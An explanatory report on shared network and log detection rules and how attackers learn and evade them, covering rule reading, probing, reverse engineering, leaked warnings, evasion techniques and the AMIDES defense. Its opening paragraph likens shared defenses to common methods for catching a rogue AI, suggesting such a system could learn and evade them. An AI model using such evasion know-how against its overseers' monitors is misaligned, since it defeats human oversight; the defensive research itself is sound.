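# Shared Cyber Defenses and Public Detection Rules as a Guide for Attackers

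## Detection rules and how organizations come to share them

Most organizations defend their computers with products, services and detection rules that many other organizations also use. A detection rule, also called a signature, is a written condition that raises an alert when recorded activity matches it. Security companies sell rules by the tens of thousands, volunteers publish others for free, and firms that guard networks for clients run the same rules for many clients at once. Sharing gives an organization expertise it could not afford alone, but an attacker who works out what one organization looks for may also learn what many others look for. Similarly, if AI developers adopted common methods for catching a rogue AI (an AI system that acts against its developers' and operators' intentions and outside their control), such a system might have only one set of methods to learn.

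### The parts of a rule

Suppose a photo-gallery program for websites has a flaw that lets anyone who requests a page named "export-all" get the full customer list. A rule against this attack might read, in plain words, "raise an alert when a computer outside the company sends our web server a request whose address contains 'export-all.'"

That sentence has the same three parts as a real rule. *Rules Format*, the official guide to rules in Suricata, a widely used program for checking network traffic, calls them the action, header and options. The action here is "raise an alert." The header limits the check to web requests from outside to the company's server. The options contain the text to look for, "export-all," and usually a title for the analyst who will see the alert, an identification number and a version number. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, divide the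 options further into those that detect and those that only document the rule. Working rules can be almost this simple. A practice example in Cisco's *Understand Snort3 Rules* looks for the single word "malicious" in a web address.

The first word of a rule is the action, which determines what the software does when traffic matches. Under "alert," it records the event and leaves the traffic alone. Under "drop," it raises an alert and discards the data, and under "reject," it sends an error message back to the sender.

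Most rules join two or more conditions with "and," so an alert appears only when every condition holds. The author of the gallery rule could also require the server's reply to contain customer records. The rule would then ignore failed requests, which would save the analysts some work. But it would also produce no alert if the records came back in a form the author had not expected.

### Where the different tools look

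Snort and Suricata are intrusion detection systems. They compare the traffic passing a point in the network with their rules. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) call Suricata the de facto standard among such systems and note that Snort's rule language is very similar.

Sigma is a format for writing rules about logs, the records that computers and programs keep of their own activity. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects an organization's logs in one place and checks them. Each SIEM has its own query language, so a converter translates Sigma rules into the one the organization uses. SigmaHQ, the project that maintains the format and its main public collection of rules, says Sigma is for logs what Snort is for network traffic and what YARA, another rule format, is for files. The gallery rule could easily be rewritten in Sigma to look for "export-all"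 in the web server's request log. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Hackländer-Jansen, Herzog and Uetz (2024) found that 41% of the rules in SigmaHQ's collection concerned the programs that start on a Windows computer and the exact commands that start them.

Endpoint protection runs on each computer, where it monitors running programs and can stop them. A network sensor would detect the request for the customer list, whereas endpoint protection on the server could identify which program opened the customer file. Many endpoint products also use machine-learning models to classify files, and these models contain no written rules to read. The tools overlap, however. Elastic, which sells both a SIEM and endpoint protection, keeps its rules for both in public repositories, and SigmaHQ lists endpoint programs that apply Sigma rules directly on the machine.

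### Attack space and signature space

The gallery rule matches a piece of text, but the company wants to detect a theft. *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, by Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, describes this gap using two sets. The attack space A contains every sequence of events in which a given attack succeeds, and the signature space S contains every sequence that matches a given rule. An evasion is a sequence in A but outside S, which means the attack succeeds and the rule does not match it. In over-stimulation, someone produces harmless activity that is in S but outside A, so that the defense raises an alert or acts without cause.

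If the gallery program also exposes the customer list through a second page with a different name, a request for that page is an attack that the rule misses, so it is in A but not in S. A visitor who opens a help article called "how to export-all your photos" triggers the rule without attacking anything, which puts the request in S but not in A. One such request is an ordinary false alarm, but sending ten thousand of them to bury the analysts in alerts is over-stimulation.

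A perfect rule would make the two sets equal. Rule writers rarely manage this, partly because they work from a handful of examples. Teuwen and colleagues measured the effect by asking 60 participants, most of them master's students with security training, to write Suricata rules from recordings of network traffic. The participants wrote rules for a warm-up exercise and three realistic attacks, and could test them on a few older recordings. The researchers then scored the rules on recordings the participants had not seen, many of them newer or more complex.

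Recall is the share of attack samples that a rule catches, an estimate of |A ∩ S| / |A|. Precision is the share of matches that are real attacks, an estimate of |A ∩ S| / |S|. Recall averaged 0.59 over all the exercises. On the three realistic attacks, it averaged between 0.37 and 0.52, while precision ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Three professional analysts did only slightly better, with a recall of 0.65. Rules from a public collection, tried on two of the attacks, reached 0.67 on one and 0.25 on the other. The hidden recordings included deliberately difficult cases, so these figures don't measure how often rules miss attacks on live networks. The gap between precision and recall is more informative than the rates themselves. A rule written from few samples tends to match part of A with few false matches and miss the rest.

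Working conditions have the same effect. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organizations about how they write and manage network rules. Sixteen brought up the false alarms that a rule causes, while three brought up missed attacks as a main concern. That makes sense, since analysts see false alarms but get no alert for a missed attack. The interviewees generally preferred specific rules to broad ones, though they knew the drawbacks. One described trying to find a pattern common to perhaps 80% of a family of malicious programs, because writing a separate rule for each member was hopeless.

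Some rules also rely on indirect evidence. Mutz and colleagues found a Snort rule that was too narrow because it matched a string of padding characters from one known attack program, and those characters had nothing to do with the flaw the program exploited. They also found a rule in a commercial product that was far too broad. It was meant to catch attacks on time-keeping servers, but it fired on any message to such a server above a certain length.

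A third source of mismatch is the detection software itself, which has to interpret raw traffic before comparing it with any rule. The computer under attack interprets the same traffic separately. If the two interpretations differ, the software may apply a rule with a sensible condition to something other than what the target receives, and rewording the rule cannot fix that.

An organization runs many rules, so a gap in one is not always a gap in the defense. An attack that avoids S₁ may still fall into S₂, and to go entirely unnoticed it has to stay outside the union of all the signature spaces in use. When Mutz and colleagues tested the commercial product with one well-known attack, three separate rules responded. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues could at least partly evade 129 of 292 Sigma rules, but this is a count of gaps in single rules, and an intruder usually has to evade more than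 one.

### From one author to many networks

Thomas Patzke wrote a rule in the Sigma format that searches the logs of Python programs for four terms that appear when a database request goes wrong, which can be a sign that someone is attacking a website through its database. Patzke's notes list ordinary software bugs as a cause of false alarms, so Patzke knew that S included events outside A. Wazuh, a free security monitoring product, reproduces the rule in its documentation for the test version of release 5.0, with Patzke's name and the original Sigma identification number still attached. Any organization that uses Wazuh with that rule switched on runs Patzke's condition, perhaps without anyone there having read it.

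SigmaHQ says that rules are peer-reviewed before they enter its collection, and it lists more than twenty projects and products that use Sigma rules. These include IBM's QRadar SIEM and Security Onion, a free monitoring platform that updates its rules automatically every day.

The sharing of network rules is more commercial. Emerging Threats, one of the two big suppliers, publishes an open set and sells a larger one. Its *Ruleset Update Summary* (2026) for May 22 lists seven new rules for everyone and 17 more for paying customers. The other big supplier is Talos, the Cisco research group that maintains the official Snort rules. Paying subscribers get those rules at once and registered users get them free 30 days later, according to a 2022 message on the Snort mailing list, *Difference community/subscription rules*. A smaller community set is open to anyone. Security Onion's *Managing Rules*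 lists free and paid sets from both suppliers that its users can choose from.

The rules are then built into security products. Feng and Sakurai (2025) point out in *Network Intrusion Detection* that Snort is the engine inside Cisco's commercial firewalls. Suricata works inside Security Onion, Wazuh and other products. In *Subscription Rulesets vs Sourcefire product rulesets*, a Talos manager's reply to a customer's question, Esler (2018) said that the rules in Cisco's Firepower product were the same as those in the Snort download, so buyers of Firepower were not getting private rules.

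Many organizations pay someone else to handle their detection rules. A security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's systems and responds to incidents, can be in-house or run by an outside company (*Ruling the Unruly*, 2025). Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán studied one such company, which watched hundreds of client networks with a combined stock of 130,000 rules, some bought and some its own. The company tested many of its own rules before use, but it put bought rules straight into operation on the assumption that the seller had checked them. It did not edit bought rules afterwards. One reason, according to interviews in *Alert Alchemy*, is that the seller's next update would overwrite any edit. Customers can switch off a bought rule but cannot permanently change it, so their copies stay identical.

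Analysts at one security firm in those interviews described how this caused disruption without an attacker. Their supplier wrote a rule that classified traffic in an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious. The firm's systems picked up the rule automatically, before anyone at the firm or its clients could review it. Many clients still used the protocol for everyday work, and one analyst said the new rule "broke everything."

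The last step is responding to a match. Microsoft manages and continuously updates the rules in Azure Firewall Premium, a firewall for customers of its cloud service. Customers who follow Microsoft's *Enable IDPS to inspect all inbound and outbound traffic on Azure Firewall* set the rules to "Alert" or "Deny," and "Deny" blocks matching traffic without waiting for a person. A false match therefore does more harm under "Deny" than under "Alert." One organization in *Alert Alchemy*, whose system dropped any traffic that matched a rule, refused all outside rules because their false alarms would have cut off clients' legitimate business.

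### Why small teams depend on shared rules

Much of these collections' appeal comes from their size. SigmaHQ reports more than 3,000 rules in its public repository, and Elastic supplies over 2,300. Nextron Systems, which sells a rule feed, offered 4,776 Sigma rules and 24,847 YARA rules in November 2026. Microsoft puts the number of Azure Firewall rules at over 67,000 in one place and over 72,000 in a post about the product, with 30 to 50 or more added each day.

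These counts are a poor measure of how much each collection covers. Two of the seven open rules in the May release from Emerging Threats detect the same malicious web domain, one in an address lookup and the other at the start of an encrypted connection. A broad Sigma rule about a technique may cover as much as many such rules.

Even so, no small team could write thousands of rules, let alone add dozens a day. Teuwen and colleagues' participants spent roughly 11 to 21 minutes on each realistic attack before their rules passed even the easy tests, even with the evidence already collected for them. Elastic observes that many security teams struggle to find time for this work at all. At least five of the nine organizations in *Alert Alchemy* used outside rules, and all five complained about the rules' quality but kept them for their breadth. An analyst at one said that the supplier's larger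 team covers common threats, which frees the organization's own rule writers to work on severe or targeted ones.

### Defensive monoculture

A defensive monoculture is a group of organizations whose defenses are so similar that one evasion works against most of them. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety. Defenses can be alike in three ways, and each can occur without the others.

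Organizations that run the same product share its way of interpreting traffic and logs, including any mistakes, even if their rules differ. Two organizations described in *Alert Alchemy* wrote a separate set of fewer than 100 rules for each client. Clients of such a firm might all use the same detection software, but an attacker would have to evade different rules at each one. A flaw in the software itself would still expose all of them.

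Organizations may also run the same rules in different products. Esler, in the answer about Cisco, said that the two systems with identical rules "operate completely differently." An attack that evades a rule because of how the rule is worded should evade it in both systems, but an attack that depends on how a product reads traffic may work against only one. Organizations that share a product may also use different rules. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán found almost no overlap among the four rulesets that their company combined.

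The third likeness is in how organizations' systems respond automatically when a rule matches. Two Azure customers with identical rules respond differently if one chooses "Alert" and the other "Deny." Over-stimulation is more dangerous where most choose "Deny," because an attacker who makes harmless traffic match a rule could cause many organizations to block things they need, without having to evade detection.

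The worry about shared defenses rests on four claims:

1. Attackers can learn the rules, by reading them where they are public or by other means where they are not.
2. Knowing the rules helps, in that it makes a successful attack cheaper or likelier than it would be for an attacker working blind.
3. The help carries over, so that what works against one organization works against many others.
4. Defenders cannot adapt in time to stop the attacker from using the same knowledge again and again.

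The worry is justified only if all four assumptions hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If the second fails, public rules are harmless. If only the third fails, each effort gains the attacker one victim, as with any other attack. The fourth is easy to overlook because suppliers release new rules so quickly, sometimes dozens in a day, but they can also leave a known gap in an old rule open for years. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán found that only about 23% of rules ever had their detection conditions updated while in use, and the interviews in *Alert Alchemy* revealed hardly any process for learning from missed attacks.

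## How attackers find out what a defense looks for

Attackers find out what a defense looks for mainly by reading published rules, testing attacks against a private copy of the product, taking the product apart, or getting hold of the warnings that software makers send to security companies before a fix is out. Reading a public rule takes minutes, but taking apart a closed product requires a specialist, and getting a leaked warning usually requires an insider. Leaked warnings describe flaws that only a small group of people know about. Some published rules also reveal such flaws, though most don't.

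### Reading published rules

An attacker with an internet connection and some familiarity with the format can read a rule in a public collection and learn the exact conditions that raise an alert. Mutz and colleagues explain that an attack avoids a match if it breaks any one of a rule's conditions, so an attacker who can read the rule can pick the easiest one to break instead of having to guess what the conditions are. Paid rules are only a little harder to get, since an attacker who can pass as an ordinary customer can subscribe.

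Security companies often publish their detection rules and explain them too. On July 17, 2026, the security firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed a way to take over a website without logging in if it runs WordPress, a very common publishing program. According to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*, tools for carrying out the attack appeared online within hours. Elastic ran the whole attack against its own endpoint protection and posted a walkthrough of the rules that caught it. The post let Elastic's customers check that they were covered, but an attacker could also use it to study the attack alongside one vendor's way of catching it.

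Companies that keep their rules private still publish descriptions of them. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for its customers' sites, describes a new rule against database attacks in a September 1 entry of its public change log, *Updated PII detection for AI Security for Apps* (2026). The entry omits the rule itself but names the two parts of a database query that the rule detects in combination. It also records that Cloudflare has switched the rule from logging matches to blocking them.

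Attackers can sometimes avoid a rule after reading only its description. RealSecure, the closed commercial product that Mutz and colleagues studied, came with a list of every rule's name, number and purpose. Three of its rules caught the researchers' test attack. The description of one included the number of suspicious fields a request had to contain to trigger an alert, so the researchers avoided that rule by using fewer.

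Published rules don't show which rules a particular organization has switched on or what its own staff have written, and they don't always show everything the software checks. When Mutz and colleagues changed their attack to avoid a published Snort rule, they unexpectedly set off a different alert, from a component that interprets web traffic before Snort applies the rules. They found the cause by reading Snort's source code, which is also public. If the code had been private, they would have had to find the cause by experiment.

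### Testing against a private copy

In black-box probing, an attacker learns what a defense detects by testing inputs against it, without seeing its rules. The attacker needs a copy of the security product, a copy of the target system and an attack that already works. Mutz and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker changes the attack, runs it on a private network, and checks whether it still succeeds and whether the product raises an alert. If the attack succeeds without an alert, the attacker has found an evasion, and otherwise the loop starts again.

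An attacker with a private copy of a defense can fail thousands of times without the defenders seeing it. On a real network, every failed attempt might raise an alert, and the defenders could use recordings of it to write a better rule. Private testing also works against products that have no written rules to read, such as the machine-learning models in endpoint protection. But if the target uses different settings or an additional set of rules, an attack that passed every private test may still raise an alert there.

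The attacker learns only whether the defense detects one version of one attack, with little indication of why. Without knowing the conditions the defense checks, the attacker cannot tell which changes are promising, and a program that makes the changes automatically may never try the one that would work. Mutz and colleagues considered the method's main weakness to be how long it can take. For example, RealSecure's most important rule against their test attack did not check the part of the attack that an outsider would most naturally try to disguise, so someone working by trial and error could have spent a long time disguising it for nothing.

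Attackers can use public rules to probe closed products faster. Three of the researchers had earlier built a tool called Mucus, which generates traffic from Snort's public rules. They could send that traffic to a closed product and see which of Snort's conditions it also responded to. They had first asked the makers of closed products for their rules and offered feedback on how well the rules worked, but the makers were too worried about competitors copying the rules to share them.

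Probing is probably no longer as slow as critics said in 2005, when a person often had to make each change and check each result by hand. The work is repetitive and a program can verify success, so it is the kind of task that people now give to AI agents.

### Taking a closed product apart

Makers of closed products often claimed that secret rules made their products harder to evade, and Mutz and colleagues tested this claim. They chose a known flaw in Apache, then the most widely used web server, and an attack program already circulating online that exploited it. They tried the attack against Snort, whose rules and code anyone could read, and RealSecure, which was generally considered the most widely deployed commercial intrusion detection system of the time. They didn't need to buy RealSecure, because its maker, Internet Security Systems, offered a trial version for download.

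RealSecure's maker had turned each check directly into machine code. The researchers had hoped to extract most of the rules at once, but they found neither a file of rules that the program loaded when it started nor a recognizable list in its memory. Recovering all the rules would have meant working out what the whole program did.

They therefore studied the rules one attack at a time. They wrote a tool that recorded every instruction the program ran between the arrival of a piece of traffic and the alert. Even a single empty message produced a record several million lines long. But the maker had made no obvious attempt to scramble the code, and the rule numbers in the published list helped the researchers find where the match occurred in each record and read the rule from the checks just before it.

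The version of the attack that evaded Snort still set off all three RealSecure rules, so knowing how to evade one product was not enough to evade the other. This also suggests that RealSecure's maker had not copied Snort's rules. RealSecure's main rule looked for the flaw itself, whereas the Snort rules looked for text found in particular attack programs. Once the researchers had recovered RealSecure's checks, however, they evaded all three rules. They got past the main one because RealSecure followed the official standard for web requests strictly and Apache was more lenient, so the two programs interpreted the same request differently.

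Mutz and colleagues wrote in one place that "security through obscurity does not work" and in another that secrecy does not necessarily make a system more resistant. Their experiment supports only the second, weaker claim. They acknowledge that the results cover one commercial system, and the full comparison with Snort uses one flaw in one web server. They also don't report how long they worked on each system, so readers can't tell how much longer RealSecure took than Snort.

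Secrecy did slow the researchers, who never obtained RealSecure's full set of rules and had to build a new tool to learn even a few of them. This difficulty would seriously hinder an attacker who wanted to search thousands of rules for the weakest, but it would hardly matter to one who only wanted to hide an attack they already had. The researchers expected the work to be even harder if the maker deliberately scrambled the code, and they left that case for later study. The delay would still have to be weighed against the disadvantages of secrecy for defenders.

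### Rules that reveal the flaw they protect

A rule can also reveal a flaw to attackers who didn't know about it. Suppose a security company finds out about the photo-gallery flaw before the gallery's maker has fixed it, and sends its customers the rule that looks for "export-all." The rule makes those customers safer, but anyone who reads it learns which page to request from every gallery site the company doesn't protect, without having to discover the flaw themselves.

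A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet. In 2007 TippingPoint, which sold intrusion prevention systems (intrusion detection systems that can also block traffic), paid outside researchers for zero-days through its Zero Day Initiative and gave its customers rules, which it called filters, against them. At that year's Black Hat conference, Robert Graham and David Maynor of the security firm Errata Security showed how to recover the flaws from the filters. Dark Reading's *Black Hat* reports that TippingPoint encrypted its filters but hid the key inside the same update, so Graham and Maynor only had to find it. They said they had done the same with rules from Cisco, Juniper Networks and McAfee.

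The TippingPoint filters were therefore easier to recover in bulk than RealSecure's rules. Graham recommended that companies compile their rules into machine code before shipping them, as RealSecure's maker already did. He called this only a first step and said that companies could not fully protect their rules without special hardware. The experiment by Mutz and colleagues fits his view, since the compiled rules delayed them but did not stop them.

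Graham also said that attackers had used the method first, and that at least two hacking groups had used a TippingPoint filter to write attacks on a flaw that won a $10,000 Apple hacking contest earlier that year. One person who had been relying on these free zero-days was supposedly annoyed at Errata Security for drawing attention to them. If this is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that attackers use the method outside research, but Graham is the only source and did not name the groups.

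After the demonstration, TippingPoint temporarily withdrew the filters, changed how it stored and delivered them, and then supplied them only to customers who asked for them. Terri Forslof, who managed its security response, accepted that people could reverse engineer any product with such filters, but argued that protecting customers early was still worth the risk. Whether it is worth the risk depends on who would otherwise have found the flaw. If attackers are already using it, a filter reveals little and protects customers a lot. Graham objected mainly to filters for flaws that nobody was exploiting, which Graham thought companies released to advertise that they had been first.

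Five years later, Graham gave a more modest account in Errata Security's *ICYMI* (2012). He wrote that recovering flaws from rules was a little harder than people might think, because TippingPoint's filters contained less detail than the company's advertising implied. A rule against a recent flaw in Microsoft's web browser, for example, would typically contain the name of the vulnerable command but no description of the flaw. Graham thought a skilled attacker could often work out the rest. According to the post, the FBI had pressed the two researchers to cancel their 2007 talk for national security reasons. They gave it anyway because they assumed that Chinese government hackers, if they were as active as many people believed, already knew the method.

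### Early warnings to security companies

Rule writers need to know about a flaw before they can write a rule for it, so software makers sometimes tell them in advance. Microsoft has done this since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) explains that selected security companies usually receive details two weeks before Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, so they can have rules ready on the day the flaw becomes public. The details have included proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the attack. The companies sign agreements to keep the details secret.

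To use this route, an attacker needs membership in the program or a source inside a member company. The attacker may then get a working demonstration of an attack that most of the world cannot yet stop, along with the information many companies will use to write their new rules. Graham's 2012 post repeated a rumor that the program was leaking zero-days, then added the correction that Microsoft tells partners only about flaws for which it has already prepared a fix. A leaked notice should therefore lose much of its value after about two weeks, at least against organizations that install a working fix.

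At least one partner has broken the agreement. Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech in 2012 for leaking program data, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint*. A much larger case in 2025 is less certain. It involved SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organization, and specifically the copies that organizations run on their own servers. Outlook Business and Paganini give these dates:

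| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest |
| June 24 | Microsoft sends partners a first notice |
| July 3 | Microsoft sends a second notice |
| July 7 | Microsoft sends a third notice, and the earliest known exploitation begins |
| July 8 | Microsoft releases fixes, which prove incomplete |
| July 21 | Microsoft releases the final fixes |

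Attackers took over more than 400 servers. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China and described two of them as working for the state. The victims included at least half a dozen US government agencies, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington.

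The suspicion of a leak rests mostly on timing. Its best-known proponent is Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which TippingPoint once ran. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports his reasoning. The first notice goes out exactly 14 days before the fixes, and the attacks started inside that window. Childs also pointed out that the attackers' method got around a fix that Microsoft did not release until the following day. He called misuse by someone in the program the "likeliest scenario."

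This is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but there are other possible explanations. The attackers could have found the flaw on their own, and a method that differed from the contest entry might have got around the fix by luck. Someone outside the program could also have leaked the details, because others had known about the flaw since May. Paganini quotes Childs as saying that a leak had happened "somewhere."

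In July, Microsoft limited what the program sends to partners in countries, including China, where companies must report software flaws to the government. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the change followed a Microsoft inquiry into whether a leak had led to the attacks. It does not report that Microsoft found one, and no public finding since then appears to have established a leak in the SharePoint case. Microsoft would have had reason to close off an obvious risk with or without proof, so the change does not by itself show that the Chinese government passes program information to its hackers, as FDD wrote that it "appears to confirm." FDD does cite an earlier suspicion that a Chinese partner misused the program before attackers broke into tens of thousands of organizations through Microsoft's email software in 2021. Windows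 Central quotes China's foreign ministry as saying about that earlier case that China opposes all hacking.

The affected partners now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, the part of the notice that an attacker could use immediately. The description may still reveal too much, if Graham is right that a skilled attacker can often start from the name of a vulnerable command. The change also leaves those partners with less to test their own rules against.

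### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A case from October 2026 gives some idea of what attackers gain from a leaked warning that doesn't describe how the flaw works. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. With them, an attacker could take over a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, quietly worked with the largest web-hosting companies on fixes and planned to release them to everyone on October 21.

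On October 20, a pseudonymous user posted about the PHP flaws on the forum Hacker News. According to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026), the user listed the flaws' official identification numbers and the affected versions, and said attackers could use the flaws to take over a server. The user did not explain how, and got the release date and the severity score wrong. Authorities in Britain and the European Union told organizations to prepare to install the fixes at once. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, some French public bodies and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they waited.

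At least one attacker knew more about the flaws than the forum post revealed, and knew it earlier. Amazon runs decoy servers to record what attackers try, and one of them recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, three days before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers could not say where the attacker had learned of the flaws. More attempts, apparently from several sources, came in the 12 hours before the release, and the forum post might have prompted some of them.

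The release of the fixes had a far larger effect than the leak. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, counted thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. PHP's code is public, so anyone could compare the old and new versions and see what had changed. Like TippingPoint's filters, a fix protects those who install it but also shows others where to look for the flaw.

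Most of these attempts seem to have failed. By October 26, one set of sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers with settings that favored the attacker. The research group Unit 42 withdrew an earlier statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaking into a network connected to the US government.

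Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the months of private preparation, and luck, with preventing a first wave of mass break-ins, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small amount of damage doesn't settle the question, because it may be partly due to organizations fixing their servers quickly or taking them offline. Many servers will also stay exposed for a long time, because PHP 8.1 and older versions have no official fixes and their owners have to move to a newer version.

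A hint is more useful to an attacker when it takes less work to turn into an attack. Whittaker reports that researchers noticed bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them, and that the team at Calif built working attacks in 2026 with the help of AI. Companies that publish the names and short descriptions of their rules, or send partners a written summary without code, are relying on the remaining work being difficult, and it may soon become easier.

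## What an attacker can do with a known rule

An attacker who knows a rule can evade it to hide an intruder, or trigger it deliberately, which is called over-stimulation. Over-stimulation wastes the defenders' time, and if the defense blocks or deletes things automatically, it can also damage the organization the defense is supposed to protect.

### Evading public Sigma rules

In the most detailed study of evasion, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues could at least partly evade 129 of 292 public Sigma rules. The 292 were all the rules about newly started Windows programs among the 707 in SigmaHQ's collection on February 4, 2021. When a program starts, Windows can record the command line, the full text of the instruction that started it. These rules search that text more often than anything else. The researchers assumed that an attacker who can start a program can also choose how to word the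 instruction.

The researchers read each rule and any reports it cited, carried out the malicious action on a Windows 10 computer, and checked that the rule matched. Then they looked for a command that did exactly the same thing without matching, and made sure it did not trigger any Sigma rule that the original command had not triggered.

| Result | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 |
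| Partly evaded | 19 |
| Possibly evadable, but not confirmed | 51 |
| Faulty | 12 |
| No evasion found | 100 |

A rule counted as partly evaded if it listed several alternative conditions and the researchers could get past at least one of them but not all. For the 51 unconfirmed rules, the researchers either couldn't get the software involved, which was mostly malware, or would have needed too much time. The 12 faulty rules failed to detect what they were written to detect, even when nobody was trying to evade them. The researchers sent corrections to SigmaHQ, which fixed four rules as a result.

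Every evasion used one or more of five types of change. Suppose an office has a program that prints documents when someone types a request, and a rule that raises an alert when a request contains the exact text "print payroll copies 12." The program also accepts variations on that wording, which don't trigger the alert.

| Type of change | What the attacker does | Request that has the same effect |
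|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds characters that the program ignores | print "payroll" copies 12 |
| Substitution | Uses a synonym that the program accepts | print payroll duplicates 12 |
| Omission | Leaves out characters that the program doesn't need | print payroll cop 12 |
| Reordering | Puts the parts in a different order | print copies 12 payroll |
| Recoding | Writes the same value in another notation | print payroll copies XII |

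All five requests produce the same 12 copies without matching the rule, because the print program accepts more wordings than the rule covers. Similarly, Mutz and colleagues got past RealSecure's main rule because Apache was more lenient about web requests than RealSecure was.

People can also evade a rule by accident. Someone who always types "cop" because it is shorter would avoid the alert without knowing the rule existed. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues counted accidental evasions along with deliberate ones, because the defenders miss the attack either way. The researchers found no reliable data on how common evasions are on real networks.

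The study shows that people who can read these rules can often evade them, but it had no comparison group that worked without the rules, so it doesn't measure how much reading them helped. For some rules it may have helped very little, because an attacker who put quotation marks around everything out of habit would have evaded them anyway. Reading a rule helps more when an attacker who hadn't read it would disguise the wrong thing, as could easily have happened with RealSecure's main rule.

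### Why rewriting the rules doesn't close the gap

The author of the print rule could try to list every wording, but the list would grow quickly. Suppose the program accepts three words for "print," four spellings of "copies" and three ways of writing 12. It also accepts the three parts of the request in any of six orders and ignores quotation marks around any of the four words. A single request then has 3 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 2⁴ = 3,456 possible wordings.

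Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues therefore think it is practically impossible to adapt such rules to every evasion. Even if a rule writer foresaw every variation, a rule that covered them all might be too complex for the software to check. A broader rule, such as one matching any request that contains the word "payroll," would catch all 3,456 wordings, but it would also flag every ordinary print job from the payroll department. Rule writers already worry more about false alarms than about missed attacks.

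Software could also remove quotation marks and spell out abbreviations in each command before comparing it with the rules, which would undo two of the five changes in the table without anyone editing the rule. Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues (2026) found in *Catch Me If You Can* that de-obfuscators, programs that strip such disguises, reversed 78.1% of the evasions from the earlier study. Some rules also withstand changes to an attack much better than others. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) generated rules from published attack programs, and these still matched 105 of 110 altered web attacks. So some of the gaps that Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues found can be closed, though not by listing wordings.

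Tidying up the text doesn't help if the attacker switches to a different tool. In the office example, the attacker would photocopy the payroll instead of printing it, and tidying the request would not turn it into "print payroll copies 12." *Catch Me If You Can* introduces SPECTRA, a program that finds such replacements automatically. De-obfuscators, the programs that do the tidying, reversed only 4.5% of SPECTRA's evasions.

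### Detecting commands that almost match

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues proposed keeping the rules as they are and adding a second check for commands that nearly match a rule. Their program, AMIDES (Adaptive Misuse Detection System), is free and open source. It relies on evasions usually looking much like the original attack. Windows has to receive a command it can carry out, so most heavier disguises are gone by the time the command is logged. The researchers say an analyst who sees such an entry can often recognize the evasion quickly.

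AMIDES works in five steps:

1. It collects two sets of examples from the organization that will use it. The organization's own rules serve as examples of malicious activity, and several days or weeks of its ordinary logs serve as examples of harmless activity. Nobody has to assemble a collection of real attacks.
2. It turns each example into a list of weighted words. It deletes quotation marks and similar characters, splits the remaining text into words, and drops long numbers and other strings that are probably irrelevant. From a rule, it takes the text that the rule searches for and leaves out any exceptions.
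3. It trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to separate the malicious lists from the harmless ones.
4. It gives each new command a score for how much it resembles the malicious group, and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. The ordinary rules keep running alongside, so the organization still gets every alert it would have had without AMIDES.
5. When it raises an alert, it also estimates which rule the attacker evaded. It has a separate classifier for each rule and shows the analyst the ten likeliest rules in order.

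The weights in the second step make rare words count for more. In the usual version of this method, a word's weight is the number of times it appears in a command multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of commands and n is the number that contain the word. If every print request contains "print," that word's weight is zero because log(1) is zero.

In the office example, adding quotation marks or changing the word order wouldn't change the score, because AMIDES deletes quotation marks and the list of weights doesn't record order. The request with "duplicates" would still share three of its four words with the rule, so it would probably score as malicious unless the office's ordinary requests often contained those words.

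The researchers trained and tested AMIDES on about 155 million records of programs starting, collected over four weeks in May 2022 from a network with more than 50,000 users. Fraunhofer, the German research organization where most of the team worked, said the data came from a German government agency. The researchers trained AMIDES on the first two weeks, then tested it on the other two, which contained about 74 million harmless records, together with 512 evasions they had written themselves, at least three for each evadable rule.

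AMIDES caught 358 of the 512 evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alerts. It ranked the evaded rule first for 63% of the evasions it caught, and in the top ten for 95%. Training took 42 minutes on one server, which could then process records 330 times faster than the network produced them at its busiest.

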